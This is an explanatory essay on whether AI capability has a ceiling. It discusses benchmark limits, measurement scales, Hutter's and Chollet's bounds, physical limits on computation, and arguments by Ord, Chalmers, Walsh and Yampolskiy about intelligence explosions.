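These definitions score what a system achieves, so people can ask how high the score could go. Those who say that machine intelligence has no limit and those who say it will soon hit a ceiling often have different things in mind. Systems can keep improving after a test has no questions left that are hard for them, and a program that already plays a game perfectly can still become faster and cheaper to run.

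### Six things people call a ceiling

| What people call a ceiling | Example | Definitions that allow it |
|---|---|---|
| The top score of a test | 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 | Any fixed test, including the AGI score and each benchmark in Epoch AI's index |
| The range of an instrument | METR's tasks, which give no reliable readings above 16 hours | Time horizons, and any index whose benchmarks models have saturated |
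| Perfect play | Tic-tac-toe | Any definition, for tasks that have a best possible result |
| The optimum of a formal measure | AIXI's score | The Legg–Hutter measure, and possibly Chollet's learning efficiency |
| Physical limits on computation | The speed of light | All of them, although the Legg–Hutter measure also ranks agents that nobody could build |
| A plateau in progress | A trend that flattens after years of growth | All of them, because it depends on how AI develops and not on the definition |

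A system that reaches one of these ceilings may be far from the others. GPT-6 Astra came within 0.1 points of the top score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness, which leaves almost no room for higher scores, though later systems may improve a great deal. A collection with more long tasks would raise METR's 16-hour limit. A system can pass the threshold in a forecasting question by any margin, so that threshold isn't a ceiling.

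Epoch AI's index has no top score, although every benchmark in it does, because it uses a logistic curve to relate a model's capability to its benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 99 per cent is 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 99.9 per cent is 6.9 units above it, and one with a perfect score would be infinitely far above it. In practice, the fit's penalty on large values keeps the estimates finite. A human percentile, by contrast, stops rising once a system beats everyone in the sample, however much better the system gets.

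### The best player and the best agent

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) also examines whether intelligence itself has an upper limit. He begins with a world that contains only games of tic-tac-toe. Several strategies in this world never lose, and no player can behave more intelligently than one that follows them. Computers a million times faster would just play the same moves a million times faster. Checkers has the same kind of limit. Yampolskiy (2017) points out in *The Singularity May Be Near* that researchers solved the game in 2007, so nobody can improve on their solution.

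Chess also has a perfect strategy. A player could find it by following every possible line of play to the end, assuming both sides always choose their best move, and then picking the move with the best guaranteed result. No existing computer could finish the calculation. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. In a world of chess games, intelligence therefore has an upper bound that players can approach but may never reach.

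For the real world, Hutter uses the Legg–Hutter measure, on which no agent can outscore AIXI. He writes that this bound, taken at face value, makes an intelligence explosion impossible, but he isn't sure it should be taken that way. A tiny difference in score between agents near the maximum might decide which survives or gains power, much as a split second decides a race, though he admits that the analogy is weak.

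The practical importance of the bound depends on how far below it people are. If they are near it, even machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people but still comprehensible to them. Hutter doubts that people are that close, but says he can't rule it out. He points out that dogs are more intelligent than worms, and people more intelligent than dogs, in ways that speed alone doesn't explain. He sees no good reason why this progression should stop at people.

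That is a reasonable extrapolation, but the measure can't confirm it, because its scores depend on the reference machine. If human behaviour is computable, as Hutter assumes, people would score near AIXI on some reference machines and near the minimum on others. Someone would have to choose a machine before asking how far people are below the maximum.

### What changes when the scale changes

Changing the scale can also remove the bound. In Hutter's example, the perfect chess program has an intelligence of 1 and the best program available at time t has an intelligence of t, so the best program reaches 1 at t = 1 without any explosion. If people report 1/(1 − t) instead, the number becomes infinite at t = 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program that scores 0.001 higher on it is only a tiny bit more intelligent.

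To interpret the formula in everyday terms, suppose a system does one task after another, and the share it gets right rises steadily from 0 to 100 per cent over a year, so that the share after t years is t. The average number of tasks it attempts up to and including its first failure is then A = 1/(1 − t). One can also report A/(1 + A), which simplifies to 1/(2 − t).

| Time t, in years | Share of tasks right | A = 1/(1 − t) | A/(1 + A) = 1/(2 − t) |
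|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 10 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 100% | Infinite | 1 |

Each row describes one system with one record of mistakes. A goes to infinity while the other two numbers have a maximum of 1, so "unbounded" here describes the scale rather than the system.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that an infinite average time between failures results from the choice of measure, because it only means that the system has stopped making mistakes at certain tasks. He compares it to the infinity at the event horizon in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from Schwarzschild's coordinates, whereas the one at the centre of the black hole remains in any coordinates.

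He applies this to METR's time horizon. Even if METR had tasks of every length and could time people who lived long enough to finish them, an infinite horizon would only mean that a system did tasks like those in the test with perfect reliability, at any length. The system might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might solve harder problems with less computing power.

As with Epoch AI's index, rescaling a measure without changing the ranking of systems doesn't change the date on which one of them reaches a given level. Whether a system has done a specific task, such as proving a particular theorem, doesn't depend on a scale. But the choice of scale can affect whether progress is exponential or accelerating, whether one system is twice as capable as another, and whether capability has a limit.

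Progress in computer chess can be called linear or exponential, depending on the scale. Computers' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, and Ord says that some papers therefore describe the progress as merely linear. Elo is a logarithmic scale, though, so when a program gains 400 points a year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by ten every year.

The difference also matters for regulation. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (October 2026), the journalist Casey Newton reported an emerging push, at a conference of AI executives and officials, to consider limits on how smart a language model may be. Such a cap would be a rule that people choose, unlike the six ceilings above. Ord mentions two possible restrictions: mandatory pauses at certain levels of capability and a speed limit on how much capability may rise each month. A pause at a stated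 level would take effect at the same point on any scale, but the effect of a speed limit would depend on the scale, because going from 90 to 99 per cent of tasks right is a 10 per cent rise in the share but a tenfold rise in A.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the idea that intelligence runs along a single line. They expect AI to remain strong in some abilities and weak in others. If so, the ranking of two systems can depend on how those abilities are weighted, though forecasters can still ask about named tasks.

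### Whether learning efficiency has an optimum

In posts from March 2026 that the economist Noah Smith quotes in the newsletter Noahpinion, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He thinks people are wrong to imagine it as a quantity that can always increase. He compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder instead of a tower taller, because further polishing makes little difference once the ball is nearly a sphere.

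A guessing game shows how efficiency can have a limit. An examiner picks one of 1,024 objects at random, and a player identifies it by asking yes-or-no questions. No question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining objects, so no player can be sure of finding the object in fewer than ten questions. A player who needs 40 questions could improve by 30 with a better strategy, but one who needs 11 can improve by only one, however intelligent she becomes.

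Chollet's 2019 formula has no stated maximum. It divides a task's difficulty by the prior knowledge and experience a system used, so the result could be very large for a system that needed hardly any of either. The formula has a maximum only if every task requires some minimum amount of information, as the guessing game does. Such a minimum is plausible if the system has to succeed reliably and not by luck.

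Randomness also limits what intelligence can achieve. If a biased coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, even the best possible forecaster can expect to call only 70 per cent of flips correctly. Smith quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that people are already close to such limits in many areas. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections. They make an exception for chess, where people turned out to be far below the best possible play. Every task may therefore have a limit, but how close people are to it has to be measured separately for each task.

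Chollet grants that clever individuals haven't quite reached the optimum, and that machines will have other advantages, such as faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. He thinks people can mostly get these advantages through external tools. A notebook, for example, improves recall.

Smith accepts that individual intelligence may have diminishing returns, but he thinks machines' other advantages would still matter. Companies can run more copies of an AI system by building more data centres, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. He also suspects that some regularities in nature are too diffuse for one person to grasp or explain to another, so a team with notebooks could never use them, but a machine that holds all the data at once might. His best example is human language, which computers learned to produce although linguists had found few simple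 laws for it. The idea that plasma physics or economics has such regularities is speculative.

Copying can make up for a limit on learning efficiency, but only if practice can happen in parallel and the copies can combine their lessons without much loss. Suppose even an optimal learner needs 10,000 hours of practice to master a trade. A thousand copies could practise for ten hours each and pool what they learned. They would still need 10,000 hours of practice in total, but they would master the trade in ten hours instead of more than a year.

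Whether such gains count as intelligence depends on the definition. Speed is one of the ten domains of the AGI score, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count thinking time. A thousand copies of a model can earn far more revenue than one copy, but they have the same time horizon because METR's tasks are hard to divide. Yampolskiy notes that most IQ tests have time limits, so people would score higher on them if they thought faster. Someone could therefore agree with Chollet about efficiency and still forecast large increases on a measure that rises with speed or the number of copies.

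### Superintelligence and the limits of physics

A definition of superintelligence written at Google DeepMind does count copies. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe a range with three named points. AGI is a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every area of human activity, and it may consist of millions of copies working together. At the far end is Universal AI, which is another name for AIXI. (Legg and Hutter helped write the paper, so its use of their measure isn't independent support for it.)

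People become more capable as their tools improve, so any standard based on human performance changes over time. In the extreme case, a group of experts could do any task by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit the experts to the technology of 2010. An ASI should at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with that technology, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. For 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 person-years of work on one problem. Nobody will assemble such a group to run the test, so this definition is better for describing superintelligence than for resolving a bet.

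ASI in this sense is a threshold, and a system can exceed it by any amount. Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, instead defines superintelligence as a maximum. In *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (Nautilus, 2026), he describes it as a system that flawlessly picks out the key features of data and predicts whatever can be predicted. A machine that outperformed every company and university but made one avoidable error would be an ASI under Genewein and colleagues' definition but not under Zenil's. A forecast of "superintelligence by 2035" could use either definition, and Zenil's is far harder to satisfy.

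Universal AI (AIXI) achieves the maximum on the Legg–Hutter measure, but Genewein and colleagues point out that a more specialised system may do better on a particular set of benchmarks. An agent that maximises a formal measure can therefore score below another system on an actual test.

Physical law also limits every system that people can build, and Genewein and colleagues list several of these limits. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so distance delays communication between the parts of a large computer. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-watt computer can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second. Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation at about 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of matter, and the Bekenstein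 bound caps the information that a region of given size and energy can hold. Hutter wrote in 2012 that computers were so far from such limits that reaching them would transform the world almost as much as an infinite explosion.

Other limits on the list may matter sooner. Experiments on living things, economies and the weather take time unless these systems can be simulated precisely enough. If a drug's effects take five years to appear, a smarter researcher still has to wait for them. The finite precision of measurements limits predictions, and building things takes time and energy.

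Mathematics also sets limits. Suppose the only way to solve a puzzle is to check all 2ⁿ combinations of n yes-or-no choices. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, effective computing power would be ten billion times greater, but a computer that can now handle 50 choices would be replaced by one that could handle only 83. Other problems, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, have no general solution at any speed. These results are less restrictive than they sound, because they usually concern the worst case and approximate methods often work well on the problems people have in practice.

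Genewein and colleagues conclude that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, but they concede that their list of limits doesn't settle whether it could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. Physical limits rule out infinite computing power, but they don't help a forecaster much with a particular task that needs only a finite amount.

### Plateaus and the speed of the loop

Progress could level off long before it reaches any physical limit, or it could speed up as AI systems help to build their successors. People who model this feedback usually assume that AI capability, A, grows at a rate of k × Aʳ, where k and r are constants. Growth is exponential if r is 1, and A becomes infinite in a finite time if r is greater than 1. With k = 1, r = 2 and a starting level of 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), the formula in the table above.

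Ord says it is remarkably unclear what A should stand for. If it stands for intelligence, modellers have to agree on what intelligence is, how to weight its parts, and what numbers to assign to systems once they have ranked them. Many recent models avoid these problems by letting A stand for computational efficiency. If engineers halve the computing power that a system needs, they can run twice as many copies. Ord calls runaway growth in this quantity an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, because the model doesn't represent individual systems becoming more intelligent. Even unlimited computing power might not produce good work in areas where nobody can check answers automatically.

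He does find one result that holds across many choices of A. He calls two measures similar if, whenever one of them grows without limit, the other does too. A and its logarithm are similar, so if one becomes infinite on a certain date, the other does as well, though one may grow faster than exponentially while the other does not. A and A/(1 + A) are not similar, because the second can never exceed 1. Anyone who claims that AI will "go to infinity" therefore needs a reason to prefer an unbounded measure.

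Real feedback also takes time, and Ord calls the time from one improvement to the next the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum above zero, only finitely many improvements can happen before any given date, so A stays finite however large each improvement is. For A to become infinite in a finite period, generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many fit into that period.

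The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers run on those computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The periods add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. But if a new generation of chips always takes at least three months to build, the first four doublings take 3.75 years, and after that speed grows only exponentially, doubling every three months, or sixteenfold a year.

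Ord considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while automation shortened the loop, continue at a steady exponential rate once the loop couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off. He models the last stage with the logistic equation, in which A grows at a rate of kA × (1 − A/K) and K is the plateau. When A is a hundredth of K, it grows at 99 per cent of the rate it would have without a plateau. That difference is too small to detect in noisy benchmark data, so a long record of exponential growth is weak evidence that no plateau is coming.

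Ord lists several reasons why growth might stop. An ideal reasoner would still need experiments and lose some unfair games. A civilisation confined to one solar system has only one star's energy. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have limits well below what physics allows, and training data may lack information about some skills. The process could also stall earlier because the AI that began it wasn't good enough. Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels, and people who assume that any explosion would produce a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine overlook most of these possibilities.

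### An explosion without a single measure

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers made an influential argument for an intelligence explosion that doesn't rely on a single measure of intelligence. In Hutter's summary of the argument, something like intelligence exists, many cognitive capacities correlate with it, and these capacities might explode, so intelligence might too. One such capacity is the ability to design AI systems. If a machine can design a slightly better designer, and that designer can do the same, the series eventually leads to machines far beyond people.

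The argument requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which Yampolskiy gives as the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next generation. This doesn't require adding up mathematics, memory and social skill, but it still raises the problem of scale, at least for design ability, because "proportionate" implies that the sizes of increases can be compared. If we know only that each machine designs a better one, the machines might solve 90, 99 and then 99.9 per cent of some fixed set of design problems, and never solve any problem outside it.

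Chalmers discusses obstacles of this kind, including limits on possible intelligence, diminishing returns and failures of correlation. Correlation would fail if, for example, machines became vastly better at designing machines but hardly better at medicine. Hutter largely agrees, but objects that the argument does not describe what a society of such machines would be like. At the time, both thought people's unwillingness to continue was the obstacle most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion, though they did not think it very likely to do so.

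The AI researcher Toby Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Walsh objects that being good at a task is different from being able to improve at it. He observed that speech recognition had become much better without helping anyone improve the learning algorithms behind it. This objection is weaker now, because AI systems write code for their successors and have found faster ways to multiply matrices. But Ord calls such cases minor examples of automation, and they don't establish the proportionality thesis.

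In his argument from limits, Walsh says that any thinking machine has to obey physical laws, and that complex systems can have limits of their own. He cites Dunbar's number, an observed correlation between brain size and group size in primates that suggests people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit, and he sees no reason to think that people are either close to it or far below it.

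Yampolskiy agrees that limits exist but replies that they may be too far away to matter. If a machine could become a million times as capable as a person before it met any limit, observers would see an explosion. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the existence of limits rules out an explosion, but Walsh claimed only that nobody knows how far away the limits are, and Yampolskiy doesn't estimate the distance. Yampolskiy also suggests that physical constants might change faster than machines improve, which is too speculative to help. On computational complexity, he is right that a machine can be superintelligent without solving unsolvable problems, but he is too optimistic that new kinds of computer will remove most of the other difficulties. Quantum computers can't determine whether an arbitrary program will stop, and nobody has shown that they can solve the hardest search problems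 quickly.

The two also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh imagines a machine whose every improvement is half as large as the last. If it starts at 1 and first gains 1/2, it can improve forever without reaching 2. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... He is right about the mathematics, but this series grows very slowly. A machine that followed it would need 12,366 improvements to reach ten times its starting level, which would take over a thousand years at one improvement a month.

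Both examples also depend on the scale. The next table shows Walsh's machine on his scale and on another scale that keeps the same order.

| Improvements made | Walsh's scale, A | 1/(2 − A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 8 |
| Without end | Approaches 2 | Grows without limit |

On the second scale, the machine doubles its score with every improvement, which is the runaway growth Walsh argued against. To have a disagreement that evidence could settle, he and Yampolskiy would need to name a task that the tenth machine in the series could or couldn't do, such as designing a working fusion reactor within a year.
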